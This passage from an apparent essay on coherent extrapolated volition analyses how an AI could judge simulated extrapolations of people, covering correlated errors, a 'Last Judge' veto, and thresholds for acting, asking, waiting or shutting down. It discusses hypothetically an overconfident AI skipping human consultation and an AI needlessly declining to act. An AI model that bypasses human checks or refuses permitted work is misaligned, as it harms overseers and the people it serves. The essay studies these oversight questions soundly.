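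Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment only once. With 1,000 disputes, the standard error of each figure is less than 2 percentage points, so chance can't explain the difference between 40 and 90 per cent. But a dispute that ended differently under the two sets of rules might also have ended differently in a second run under the same rules. Their results therefore measure how much the totals vary between settings, not the spread for any single dispute.

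*How Do Language Models Process Ethical Instructions?* (Fukui, 2026) came closer to the design an AI would need, with 15 to 25 runs for each combination of model, language and type of ethical instruction. When Llama 3.3 70B was run in Japanese, the wording of the instructions produced a pattern that did not appear in any of the three other models. The measures relied on counting keywords, so they are a rough guide to moral reasoning, but the result is a reason not to generalize from one model.

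### How far a change of values travels

Instead of changing the rules, an experimenter can change the values of a few participants and see how far the effect travels. Liu, Liu and Shen (2026), in *ValueFlow*, did this for 56 values, such as true friendship and social power. A model answered ten questions about a value after reading the answers of five others, some of which had instructions to endorse or reject it as strongly as possible. Another model scored every answer from 0 to 10. The researchers then fitted a straight line:

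y = βx̄ + c

Here x̄ is the average score of the answers the model read, y is the score of its own answers, and c is a constant. The slope β, called susceptibility, is how many points the model's score moves when the others' average moves by one. Its average over the 56 values ranged from 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.61 for Gemma 3 27B, with GPT-4o at 0.41. Susceptibility also differed greatly between values. Qwen3-8B's scores for friendship and self-discipline were hard to shift, while its score for preserving one's public image was easy to shift.

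Liu and colleagues define a network's system susceptibility as the average change in its final answers divided by the size of the change they introduced. If each layer simply passed on a fraction β of the change it received, 94 per cent would remain after three layers for a β of 0.98, 21 per cent for 0.59 and 2 per cent for 0.28. Their experiments with three values that had these susceptibilities showed the same general pattern, with the change persisting for the value at 0.98 and soon fading for the one at 0.28.

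The effect of a change also depended on the shape of the network. It was larger if the change started with a central participant or one whose answers reached many others, and smaller if that participant was also reading many unaffected answers. In a more realistic test, a planner, a drafter and a reviser wrote a text together, and the effect of a slanted instruction given only to the planner barely weakened as it passed through the other two.

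A β below 1 suggests that a group will dampen a disturbance, and a β above 1 suggests that the group will amplify it. β resembles the growth rate of a small gap between two Freds, but it measures the response to strong pressure rather than a slight nudge, because the altered participants took extreme positions. A straight line also can't represent a tipping point, such as the one at 0 in the toy equation about the harvest.

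### Comparing simulated people with real ones

None of this shows that a model can predict how a particular person's views would develop. The closest existing test is *DEBATE*, by Chuang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in which 2,788 Americans, in 697 groups of four, discussed one of 107 controversial topics. Each person privately gave an opinion on a six-point scale before and after the discussion. The researchers built a "digital twin" of each person by giving a language model the person's demographic details, initial opinion, reasons and first public post. They then compared the twin's change of opinion with the person's.

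Simulated twins of participants, built from an ordinary version of Llama 3.1 8B, agreed with one another far too readily. The standard deviation of private opinions within a group fell by 0.10 points among people and by 0.34 among the twins. Training the model on conversations from other groups reduced the twins' drop to 0.06. One participant distrusted mainstream news organizations and still called them biased in the last round. The untrained twin said it had changed its mind and finished at the opposite end of the scale, while the trained twin kept the participant's view.

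Even the trained twins were less accurate when they continued from their own simulated conversations than when they could read what people had really said. Errors build up when there is no real record to correct them. These discussions lasted less than half an hour, while an extrapolation of Fred would have to cover his next thirty years without any such record.

A longer human deliberation gave the models more trouble. In 2017 a panel of South Korean citizens considered whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, first with study materials and then in a three-day session. Jang and colleagues built 498 simulated participants from the age, sex, province, occupation and party of real respondents, and tested six models. Among people who chose a side, these were the percentages in favour of resuming:

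| Stage | Real panel | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 57.0 | 29 to 89 |
| After study materials | 59.3 | 34 to 63 |
| After deliberation | 59.2 | 31 to 49 |

With every model, most simulated participants ended up in favour of stopping construction, although the real panel favoured resuming it. Sealed monologues matched the panel no better. Telling each simulated participant their real counterpart's first answer brought the totals closer to the panel's, but mostly because the simulated participants stayed on the side they were given.

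The comparison is limited because the simulated session was much simpler than the real one, which had experts and moderators, and because five facts are a poor description of a person. Even matching the panel's totals would not have shown that the simulation predicted individuals correctly. The panel's share barely changed during the session, which could mean that nobody changed their answer or that equal numbers changed in each direction. The organizers did not release individual answers from the later stages, so nobody can check which people a simulation got right.

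A proper validation would start by recording what many people think about a question and why. Researchers would fix the simulation in advance, run it many times for each person, and give the simulated people the same materials and conversations as the real ones. They would then compare the runs with what each person concluded weeks or months later. The questions should be new, so that the results can't be in the model's training data. Jang and colleagues found that all six models could recall the Korean panel's decision, although disguising the name of the power plant made little difference to the simulations.

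The simulation would also have to beat simple alternatives. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 people change their minds. A forecast that nobody will change is 90 per cent accurate. A simulation that picks out 100 people, 40 of whom do change, wrongly picks 60 and misses another 60, so its overall accuracy is only 88 per cent. Yet it is four times as good as chance at identifying who will change, which is what matters here. Researchers should also ask people the same question twice before they reflect, to measure momentary wavering, which no simulation can be expected to predict.

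Checking the predicted spread is harder, since each person reflects only once. If 70 per cent of the runs for each of 200 people end in favour of a proposal, about 140 of those people should end up in favour of it. That result would show that the percentages are reliable on average, but not whether each person had a 70 per cent chance of ending up in favour or whether 140 had settled views one way and 60 the other.

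Between-setting variation is easier to check. Researchers could randomly assign half of the people to hear one side's arguments first and the rest to hear the other side's first, then see whether the simulation predicts the difference between the two groups. They could vary the length of reflection or the choice of companions in the same way. But they can test only settings that real people can experience, which include a month of reading but not centuries of study.

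## When low measured spread is misleading

Designers can't wait centuries to compare a long extrapolation of Fred with the real Fred, so they may instead check whether the runs agree. If the runs agree, the procedure is **reliable**, but it is **valid** only if Fred would endorse their answer. A bathroom scale that always reads 5 kilograms too high is reliable but not valid.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed data from 53 students who put hard science questions with known answers to OpenAI models, 50 times per question. When at least 80 per cent of GPT-4.1's answers to a question were the same, the most common answer was still wrong 48 per cent of the time. GPT-4.1's answers were more uniform than those of the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, but its most common answer was right slightly less often. Agreement correlated with correctness in every comparison, but the rank correlation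 was only between 0.20 and 0.59. Newer models get far more of these questions right, but Fred's volition has no answer key, so a designer couldn't tell whether uniform answers came from a good simulator or a bad one.

Models can also agree with one another more than they agree with people. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models diagnosed where school pupils had gone wrong in 100 extracts from maths tutoring. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with each other but 0.52 to 0.60 with the answers human raters settled on. Before settling on those answers, the human raters had agreed with each other less than the models did, so anyone judging by agreement alone would have trusted the models more.

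### What a thousand runs are worth

Suppose a simulator estimates many percentages, such as the share of his harvest Fred would want to give away. Its error on each question has two parts. One is random and differs from run to run, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The other is the same in every run on that question, perhaps because the simulator's model of how Fred feels about his neighbours is inaccurate. This shared part varies between questions with a standard deviation of 5 points.

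The variances are 100 and 25, so the shared part accounts for a fifth of the total. This fraction is also the correlation r between the errors of two runs, measured across questions. Averaging n runs shrinks the random part but leaves the shared part alone, and the average is as precise as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent runs. This is the variance formula for the share of humanity that agrees, turned upside down. For an r of 0.2 it gives:

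| Runs | Equivalent number of independent runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.98 |

The result cannot exceed 1/r, which is 5 here. A designer who treated the thousand runs as independent would report a standard error of 0.3 points, but the average would typically be wrong by about 5 points. Another million runs would shrink the reported standard error without making the estimate noticeably more accurate.

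We can't estimate r from the runs alone. A simulator with no shared error and one with a large shared error can scatter by the same amount on every question, and we would need known answers to tell them apart. The formula also doesn't detect a constant bias, because the correlation stays the same if every estimate is 5 points too high.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and described the upper limits on that number as "remarkably low". Language models show the same pattern when they make rough numerical estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) found almost no correlation between the random parts of two runs, but a correlation of about 0.65 between two different models' average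 errors on the same question, even on measures that limit the influence of extreme cases.

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more similar models could not raise that above 2.6. Unanimous verdicts were right 91 per cent of the time, whereas unanimous verdicts from equally accurate independent voters would have been right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The study counted an answer as correct if most of 100 people had chosen it, and some of the sentences were ambiguous, so a few of the shared errors may have been defensible readings.

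### An idea that captures every run

Even if the simulator is perfect, the path Fred follows can also introduce a distortion. Carlsmith worries that an idea might take over every version of him on the way to full information, whatever he does to avoid it, and still be in some sense wrong. If there were such an idea, all the runs would end in the same place. Changing the order of lessons or the length of reflection wouldn't expose the error, because every route to full information passes through the idea.

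Every fully informed Fred would endorse the result, so it is hard even to say what the mistake would be. An AI could stop each run just before Fred encounters the idea, tell him how the idea will affect him, and ask whether he wants to go on. If most of these Freds refuse, the later agreement is suspect. Their refusal isn't conclusive, because people sometimes refuse to hear good arguments, but it is evidence we can't get from the final answers.

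The rules of the simulation can have a similar effect. Yudkowsky worried that banning simulations detailed enough to be people might prevent the AI from extrapolating certain moral questions, such as which simulations are sentient. The AI would have to answer that question before it could apply the ban, and the ban might then distort humanity's considered answer in every run.

Some distortions may be common to all humans. Evolutionary debunking arguments hold that natural selection shaped some of our values in ways that make them untrustworthy. Dale and Saad argue in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* that, on a wide range of ethical views, aligning an AI requires dealing with these arguments. Suppose evolution left everyone with an unjustified preference for their own group. Accurate extrapolations of billions of people might preserve that preference, and the result would look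 like strong agreement. A subjectivist could reply that a value's origin doesn't make it a mistake, in which case the agreement might be valid.

### Trying until something coheres

Designers can also produce agreement by accident if they keep changing the procedure until the results cohere. Suppose 5 per cent of unsound procedures pass a coherence test. If designers try k procedures, all unsound and with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 14 per cent for three procedures and 56 per cent for sixteen.

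Strictly, a pass on the sixteenth try is as good evidence as a pass on the first, but the fifteen earlier failures are evidence that the designers are less skilled. Suppose that, before any testing, the designers are equally likely to be a good team, half of whose procedures are sound, or a poor team, with only one sound procedure in a hundred. Suppose also that sound procedures pass the test 90 per cent of the time.

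| Number of tries | Chance of a false pass if every procedure is unsound | Chance that the procedure is sound if the first pass comes on this try |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 86% |
| 3 | 14% | 72% |
| 12 | 46% | 16% |
| 16 | 56% | 15% |

Arbital gives the same warning. If it took a dozen tries to define CEV, that would suggest something was badly wrong with the way the definitions were generated, and the definition that finally passed would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden.

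Yudkowsky thought in 2004 that programmers should be allowed at least three tries at the extrapolation, but should be extremely reluctant to use sixteen. If the first failed, they should rethink their whole strategy before the second. He also worried about fairness, because people who can discard results can pick one that suits them. He counted three tries as 1.6 bits of influence over the future, the base-2 logarithm of three. By the same measure, sixteen tries would give the programmers 4 bits.

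Real tries would not be independent. If each procedure is a small variation on the last, sixteen of them may be little more likely to produce a false pass than one. But if the designers keep whichever changes raise the coherence score, they could reach a false pass sooner than the formula predicts.

Yudkowsky did not object to an automatic search for a procedure whose output coheres, on two conditions. Coherence should be the only search criterion, so that nobody can steer the search towards a favourite outcome. The search should also cover a small space of procedures that are plausibly ways of asking what humanity wants; his example varied only two settings.

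The search should also stop at the first satisfactory result instead of looking for the most coherent one. A procedure that replaced everyone with identical potted plants would produce perfect agreement, so a search for maximum coherence would favour it over any procedure that preserved real differences between people. Stopping early is safer, but the search would still accept the plants if it tried that procedure first, so the list of candidate procedures has to be short and plausible from the start.

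The procedure also must not force people's volitions to agree. Yudkowsky allowed that humanity might not want anything in the relevant sense. Averaging two opposed groups into a compromise that neither would accept answers a different question. An AI that reaches no coherent result should report this, and the safe response may be to shut down.

### The Last Judge

His final condition was that a person should check that the outcome made sense. This "Last Judge", chosen for tolerance and broad-mindedness, would return a single bit, 1 to proceed or 0 to stop. A judge can catch failures that measurements of spread miss. If a thousand runs all recommended turning the solar system into paperclips, the measured spread would be low, but almost anyone would see that something had gone wrong.

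If a judge rejected nine out of ten unsound procedures that passed the coherence test, the chance of a false pass would fall from 14 to about 1.5 per cent over three tries, and from 56 to about 8 per cent over sixteen. These figures assume that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the test's, but a judge who shares humanity's evolved biases would miss the same errors as everyone else.

The opposite danger is that the judge rejects a good future. Yudkowsky expected even the best future to contain something that would horrify people today, just as the America of 2000 would have horrified Americans in 1800. He asked whether the past should have a veto. Arbital describes a hypothetical in which ancient Greeks build a CEV, look at the result and are appalled to find no glorious deaths in combat. But if the Greeks refuse on principle to look, they might miss an obvious error that turns their world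 into paperclips.

Limiting the judge to one bit reduces the temptation to meddle. Yudkowsky wrote that the judge may switch the process off but not steer it. Arbital even suggests putting the judge in a room with explosives that go off if the answer is 0, so that the programmers learn only that the answer was no. This matters because a judge with enough retries can use vetoes to steer the outcome. A judge who can reject fifteen futures and keep the sixteenth has a good chance of getting one that matches his or her own politics. Limiting retries therefore protects against the judge as well as against the designers.

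A Last Judge's yes-or-no decision can still be hard. Yudkowsky imagined a future that let infants follow their own extrapolated volitions, which might lead them away from becoming human at all. The judge would see weeping parents and read wise philosophical justifications. Yudkowsky didn't expect this to happen, but he thought that if he wrote down ten such questions, he would not get all ten right. A Last Judge protects well against obvious disasters, but much less well when a shocking result might be either a moral discovery or a mistake. Arbital also warns that looking could be dangerous, because a simulated future could contain things that hack the viewer's mind.

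*The proposal to add a "Last Judge" to an AI*, a LessWrong post, argues against relying on an extrapolated judge, even though such a judge might understand more and be harder to shock. If the judge's extrapolation and the AI's goal rest on the same false assumption about what a human mind is, the procedure might produce a judge who knows it was never based on a real human, feels uncomfortable about overruling humans, and approves a terrible plan. Requiring the judge to endorse its own extrapolation could make this worse by selecting for minds that don't see the flaw.

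The post also describes a sensible team that switches the judge off after several vetoes because they suspect a bug and fear a rival will launch first. It compares a judge to a seatbelt, which is useful unless the driver thinks it makes crashes harmless.

Arbital's proposal has a similar weakness. The AI would use the extrapolated volition of the people who contributed to the project to approve or reject the extrapolated volition of everyone. If it was rejected, the AI would try one fallback, which leaves out people who would ignore others' welfare if they had unchecked power, and then stop. This keeps the number of tries low, but an error in how the AI extrapolates people would affect the contributors' extrapolated volition too.

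### Other simulators and known answers

Building several simulators separately would help if they made different mistakes, but with language models the benefit has been small. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. On one set of benchmarks, two models from different companies with no publicly known connection gave the same wrong answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that groups of models chosen for their diversity gave the same wrong answer only slightly less often than other groups of similar ability, and the difference could have been due to chance.

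Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why diversity may achieve so little. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

In one set of experiments, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 on one measure. If each model accepts 20 per cent of false claims, that reduces the share of false claims both accept from 9.8 to 8.2 per cent. Halving each model's error rate while leaving the correlation at 0.36 would reduce the share to 4.2 per cent. Two accurate simulators with similar designs may therefore be safer than two less accurate ones with different designs.

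Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without an answer key. They asked models about pairs of opposite claims, such as that 61 is smaller than 72 and that it is larger. Two models that accept both claims must share an error. But the check misses the error if both models accept only the false claim, because their answers are then as consistent as correct ones. The check is also harder to use on Fred, who might sincerely object both to staying in his village and to leaving it. A contradiction in the simulator's answers could be an accurate reproduction of his own confusion.

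Another test is to challenge the agreed answer. In *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), researchers showed language models evidence against their unanimous answers to medical questions. Across three benchmarks, wrong answers changed 14 to 27 per cent of the time and correct ones only 3 to 6 per cent. An AI could similarly show each extrapolated Fred the best case against his conclusion.

If a challenge changes an answer, that is a useful warning, but an unchanged answer is only weakly reassuring. Suppose 200 of 1,000 unanimous answers are wrong, and the challenge changes 20 per cent of the wrong answers and 4 per cent of the correct ones. Of the 928 unchanged answers, 160 are still wrong, so the error rate falls only from 20 to about 17 per cent.

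The most direct remedy is to test the simulator on questions whose later answers are known. Unlike repeated runs, this could reveal a constant bias and the correlation between errors. Designers should keep some of the questions secret and use them only once, because a team that adjusts its simulator after every failure will eventually fit it to the test questions. They could also build deliberately unsound procedures, such as one that quietly brainwashes Fred, and count how many pass. This would estimate the false-pass rate, though only for the kinds of flaw they had thought of.

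If a simulator makes no serious errors on 300 independent questions, its designers can be 95 per cent confident that its error rate on questions of that kind is below about 1 per cent. But people's later answers are shaped by aging, conversations with friends and perhaps propaganda, so they may differ from what those people would think after the idealization that CEV calls for.

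## How much variance should lead an AI to decline to act

Suppose Fred would endorse draining the marsh beside his village in 85 of 100 runs. The AI could drain it, leave it alone, ask somebody, or shut down. The 2004 text has rules for choosing among these options, but no threshold to compare with the 85.

### The rules of 2004

The rules concern "influence", Yudkowsky's word for what the AI does to serve goals on which people's extrapolated volitions cohere. Keeping humanity out of a narrow range of futures takes little influence, so it needs little consensus. Steering humanity into a narrow range takes far more of both, because picking one of 100 possible futures rules out 99 that people could otherwise have chosen.

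Spread, muddle and distance weaken the influence of "do this" much faster than that of "don't do that". Yudkowsky thought that an 80 per cent chance of our remote future selves valuing cheesecake hugely might not be a good reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but was probably a good reason to stop them from destroying the cheesecakes they already had. Our distant selves should have a strong power to warn us that we will regret something, and a much weaker power to tell us what to do.

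The consensus an instruction needs should depend on how many futures it rules out, not on whether it is worded as a prohibition. "Don't live anywhere except Australia" rules out nearly every future, so it should need as much consensus as an order to move there.

Where humanity's course is unpredictable, the AI leaves options open and waits for people to decide. Spread and muddle add to what Yudkowsky called chaos. When there is too much of it, a young Friendly AI leaves the problem pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself, or goes through a controlled shutdown rather than guess. If humanity's volition is too chaotic to extrapolate at all, the attempt must "fail visibly and safely". Yudkowsky didn't say how much chaos is too much, how to add muddle to spread, or when the AI should suspend itself rather than call a programmer.

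Like the rules for coherence, these soon became optional, because they could block improvements. Suppose the programmers' first procedure has ten flaws, and 80 per cent of humanity would support correcting each one. If each correction needs 90 per cent support, all ten flaws stay. A requirement to compromise is especially hard to remove, since people would have to compromise on how to remove it. He wanted a strong enough majority to be able to rewrite the procedure completely. The ban on guessing seems to have survived, because he repeated near the end of the essay that an AI should never force an answer out of an inadequate procedure.

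### Arbital's version

According to the later account on Arbital, the AI should ignore matters on which people's volitions fail to cohere. If their volitions don't cohere on anything, even on not being turned into paperclips, the designers have probably picked a silly definition of volition and should rethink it.

Arbital bases this view on what it means to help people. If two people want juice and you can bring only one kind, you should look for a kind they both like. If there isn't one, you could bring something that one likes and the other doesn't mind, and toss a coin to decide whose preference to favor. If people are starving, you can at least give them pizza with a topping they currently like. Refusing to deal with someone whose preferences are circular would not be helpful. On this view, disagreement about toppings is a reason not to impose one, but people should still be fed.

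The staged fallback on the same page gives an AI a different reason to decline, because the contributors' extrapolated volition can veto even a coherent result. They must judge whether the first result is too horrible to allow. The AI removes from their extrapolation any thought that the fallback might suit them better, so that they don't veto the first result just to get one they prefer. If they reject the fallback too, the AI shuts down safely, and the project either starts rethinking or follows a course that people agreed on in advance. Arbital argues that fairness doesn't require running the fallback anyway, because it doesn't oblige people to run something they would regret having built.

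### Toppings and poison

A limit on total variation gives absurd results as a test for "too much chaos". Suppose that Fred's favourite pizza topping is equally likely to be any of twenty, and that he objects to poison in 999 of 1,000 runs. The entropy of his favourite topping is log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits, and two runs disagree about it 95 per cent of the time. The entropy of his view on poison is about 0.01 bits. An AI that shut down whenever the total exceeded 1 bit would leave poison on the pizza because the runs disagree about his favourite topping.

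A low total entropy can be just as misleading. If Fred endorses an act in 95 per cent of runs, the entropy is only 0.29 bits, but the Freds in the other 5 per cent may consider it a catastrophe. The entropy would be the same if Fred opposed the act in 95 per cent of runs.

AI agents that carry out tasks on a computer raise the same difficulty. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an agent's choices may have high entropy because several actions are equally valid, rather than because the agent is likely to fail.

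Even for a single act, the AI should measure how often the act is acceptable rather than how often it comes first. Mushrooms might be Fred's favourite in 5 per cent of runs but acceptable to him in 95 per cent. Yudkowsky guessed that CEV should look for something good enough across the whole spread of possibilities, rather than for anybody's optimum. Suppose one plan scores 100 in 80 per cent of runs and 0 in the rest, while another scores 70 in all of them. The first has the higher average, but if 50 is good enough, only the second is good enough in every run.

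The AI should therefore decide act by act. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) supports this from the perspective of people delegating decisions. It finds that delegating every decision to an agent with different values requires near-perfect alignment. Letting an AI remove poison requires much less alignment than that.

### A threshold for one act

Engineers have worked on a simpler version of this problem since the 1950s. Some classifiers, programs that sort things into categories, have a "reject option" that lets them give no answer. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys these programs and assigns separate penalties to a correct prediction, a wrong one and a rejection. An AI that is unsure what Fred would want can use the same three penalties to set a threshold for declining to act.

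Let p be the probability that Fred's extrapolated volition endorses the act. Let B be the benefit of acting if it does, H the harm of acting if it doesn't, and C the cost of declining. The expected values are:

- Acting: pB − (1 − p)H
- Declining: −C

Acting is better when

p > (H − C) / (B + H)

Suppose draining the marsh does 1 unit of good if Fred's volition favors it (B = 1) and 9 units of harm if his volition opposes it (H = 9). If leaving the marsh alone does no harm, the threshold is 9/10, and a 0.85 probability that his volition favors draining is too low. Now suppose mosquitoes from the marsh are spreading malaria, so leaving it alone does 5 units of harm. The threshold falls to 4/10, and the AI should drain the marsh.

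C must not include the benefit the AI misses by declining, because B already covers it. Someone who counted it twice would set C at 1 instead of 0, get a threshold of 0.8, and wrongly drain a marsh that had no malaria.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes the same arithmetic for testing language models. The test instructions tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated level t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, as in the case of the marsh without malaria.

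Engineers call the standard rule Chow's rule, after a researcher who published an early form of it in 1957 for machines that read printed characters. In the version for two categories, the loss is 1 for a mistake, 0 for a correct answer and c for a rejection, so the classifier should answer only if one category has a probability above 1 − c. This is the marsh formula with B = 0, H = 1 and C = c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that the decision depends only on which side of the threshold the probability falls. If c is 0.2, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. This is useful for extrapolated volition, where nobody can expect to estimate probabilities very precisely.

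The threshold also explains most of the cheesecake rule. Suppose that encouraging cheesecake has the same stakes as draining the marsh, so it needs a probability of 0.9, and 0.8 isn't enough. Protecting existing cheesecakes has roughly the opposite stakes. Protection saves something worth 9 if our future selves value the cheesecakes and loses 1 if they don't, so the threshold is only 0.1.

Distance lowers p, the probability that our future selves care about cheesecake. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the reasoning behind the prediction is sound, and that the chance they care is 80 per cent if it is sound and 10 per cent if it is not. Then p is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17. This is still high enough to justify protecting cheesecakes, but far too low to justify promoting them. The prohibition requires a lower probability here because little is lost by obeying it. A ban on a medicine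 that might save a million lives would require a much higher one.

### What the runs leave out

The fraction of runs that endorse an act is not the same as p, because runs can share an error. Suppose 98 of 100 runs endorse draining the marsh, but there is a 20 per cent chance that a flaw in the simulator makes its answer no better than a coin toss. Then p is 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.88, which is below 0.9.

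Hendrickx and colleagues describe two reasons for a classifier to reject a case. In ambiguity rejection, the classifier can't recover the right answer for cases of that kind, perhaps because the categories overlap, and more data may not help. In novelty rejection, the case is too unlike anything in the training data. Ambiguity resembles spread and novelty resembles distance, although novelty comes from a gap in the training data and distance comes partly from a gap in Fred's understanding.

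An AI needs to check for both ambiguity in the answers and novelty in the question. The 100 educated Freds all agreed that an AI should not be able to change its own goals, but the question was far from anything the hunter-gatherer Fred had considered. An AI can check for novelty before the extrapolation starts, so it can catch this problem even when the answers would be unanimous.

Errors in p may also justify different thresholds for different kinds of act. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) found that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposed a separate threshold for each category. If a simulator was known to exaggerate people's enthusiasm for big projects but not their fear of poison, its designers could raise the threshold only for the projects.

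Thresholds for single acts can also miss a danger that many acts share. An AI might carry out 1,000 projects, each with a 95 per cent chance of endorsement. If the failures are independent, about 50 projects will go wrong, and people may be able to cope. If all the projects rest on one assumption about human nature, there is a 5 per cent chance that all 1,000 go wrong together. The expected number of failures is the same, so the formula doesn't distinguish the two cases unless H reflects how much worse it is for all the projects to fail at once. A limit on how many acts may depend on one untested assumption would help.

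### Asking somebody

An AI that declines to act by calling a programmer might still end up acting. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a game in which a robot tries to serve a human whose preferences it doesn't know. The robot can decide for itself, defer to the human or do nothing. The best choice depends on how uncertain the robot is and how rational the human is.

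In the marsh example, with p at 0.85 and no malaria, draining the marsh has an expected value of 0.85 − 0.15 × 9 = −0.5, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If the AI asks somebody who gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time, the expected value is about 0.74, less any value lost by asking. If that person is right only 61 per cent of the time, asking is no better than doing nothing.

An overconfident AI has little reason to ask anyone. If it wrongly puts p at 0.999, it expects a payoff of 0.99 from acting and only 0.95 from consulting the same reliable adviser. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell showed that an AI uncertain about its goal benefits from letting a human switch it off, because the human's decision is evidence that continuing would have been bad. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes a similar weakness in this result, which degrades if the AI is overconfident or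 the human is irrational.

Extrapolation makes it harder to find a reliable adviser. The AI extrapolates Fred's volition because his present judgement may be mistaken. He can probably give a good answer about the marsh once someone explains the malaria, but his answer about the code of a Friendly AI might be no better than chance. The AI is therefore likely to need Fred's help most when the extrapolation covers a long distance, which is where asking him works least well.

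A programmer can help in a different way, by checking whether the simulator has broken. But a programmer who settled the question about the marsh would be replacing Fred's volition with their own. Programmers, like the Last Judge, may stop the process but not steer it, so the call for help should presumably end in a repair or a stop.

### Irreversible acts and the value of waiting

Two acts can have the same chance of being wrong and still call for different decisions. An agent that opens the wrong file can close it, while an agent that emails the wrong person may do permanent harm. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* uses this example to argue that the risk of failure alone can't determine when to intervene. One should compare the expected results of intervening and of letting the agent continue.

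Suppose that in a year the AI will know for certain whether Fred endorses draining the marsh, and that waiting costs w. If it waits, it will drain the marsh only if he does. The expected value of waiting is pB − w, and waiting beats acting now when

p < 1 − w/H

With H at 9 and w at 0.1, the AI should wait unless p is above 0.989. The earlier threshold of 0.9 was too low because it was calculated as if the AI could not act later.

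This calculation assumes that the drained marsh is lost for good. If the AI could flood it again, limiting the total harm of a mistake to 0.5 instead of 9, it should wait only if p was below 0.8. At 0.85, it should drain only a marsh that it can restore.

Restoring the marsh might not restore Fred's earlier values, though. If he has planted the new land and fed his children from it, he may now object to losing it, whatever he would have said before. The AI would then have changed the person whose endorsement it was trying to predict. An AI should count an act as reversible only if it can undo the act's effects on people's values as well as on the landscape.

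Waiting is useful only if something will change. If the AI doesn't know a fact about Fred, it can study him, and if Fred hasn't made up his mind, he may do so later. But if two equally defensible procedures give opposite answers, they will probably still do so next year, and the AI will have lost 0.1 by waiting, with no benefit.

Yudkowsky used a similar argument for starting with humanity's collective volition rather than giving each individual a separate wish. Both starting points were uncertain, and he preferred the one that people could reverse. A collective procedure could later decide to leave everything to individuals, but individuals under separate procedures could not redesign the arrangement, so any mistake in it would be permanent.

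An agent must also notice in time that it should stop. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents know when not to act, points out that the reason to stop may appear only after an agent has started using its tools. If the agent recognizes that reason only after an irreversible step, admitting the mistake can't undo that step. In one of the benchmark's tasks, frontier models behaved in four different ways, only one of which counted as a successful abstention. The benchmark also scores agents on acting when they should, so an agent can't do well by refusing everything.

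An AI that followed these thresholds would also need to change its behaviour with the stakes, since acting on the same marsh requires a probability of 0.9 in a healthy year and 0.4 during a malaria outbreak. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports that earlier training methods that rewarded correct answers, penalized errors and allowed abstention gave a model one fixed attitude to risk. In one attempt to fix this by stating the threshold in the prompt, behaviour stayed the same across thresholds. The paper's new method trains models to decide whether to answer based on the confidence target they are given. An AI acting for Fred would need a similar skill, but the training depends on knowing which answers are correct, and nobody knows that about Fred's extrapolated volition.

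### When nobody knows the probability

Sometimes the AI can't give p a single value, because p depends on how much weight each idealization procedure deserves. If people can't agree on the weights, the AI may know only that p lies between 0.3 and 0.95. A range is enough to decide whether to act if it lies entirely on one side of the threshold, but if the threshold falls inside the range, the AI needs another rule.

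One option is to assume the worst and choose the act with the best expected value at the least favourable p. Since the cost of declining is the same for every p in this example, the AI acts only if the bottom of the range is above the threshold. Another is minimax regret, which picks the choice whose largest possible regret, measured here in expected value, is smallest. With B = 1 and H = 9, the two rules give these results:

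| Cost of declining | Threshold | Worst-case rule | Largest regret from acting | Largest regret from declining | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | Decline | 6 | 0.5 | Decline |
| 5 | 0.4 | Decline | 1 | 5.5 | Act |

In this example, minimax regret amounts to comparing the middle of the range, 0.625, with the threshold. Under the worst-case rule, the AI would leave the marsh alone during the malaria outbreak because p might be slightly below 0.4, even though it might also be far above.

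Minimax regret can make the AI reckless, though it looks more sensible here than the worst-case rule. If the AI knew nothing about p, the range would run from 0 to 1 with a midpoint of 0.5, and the AI would drain the marsh during the outbreak without any evidence of what Fred wanted. The worst-case rule has the opposite fault, because anyone who gets one hostile procedure onto the list can veto almost everything. Both rules depend only on the ends of the range, so they give a lot of power to whoever decides which procedures are admissible.

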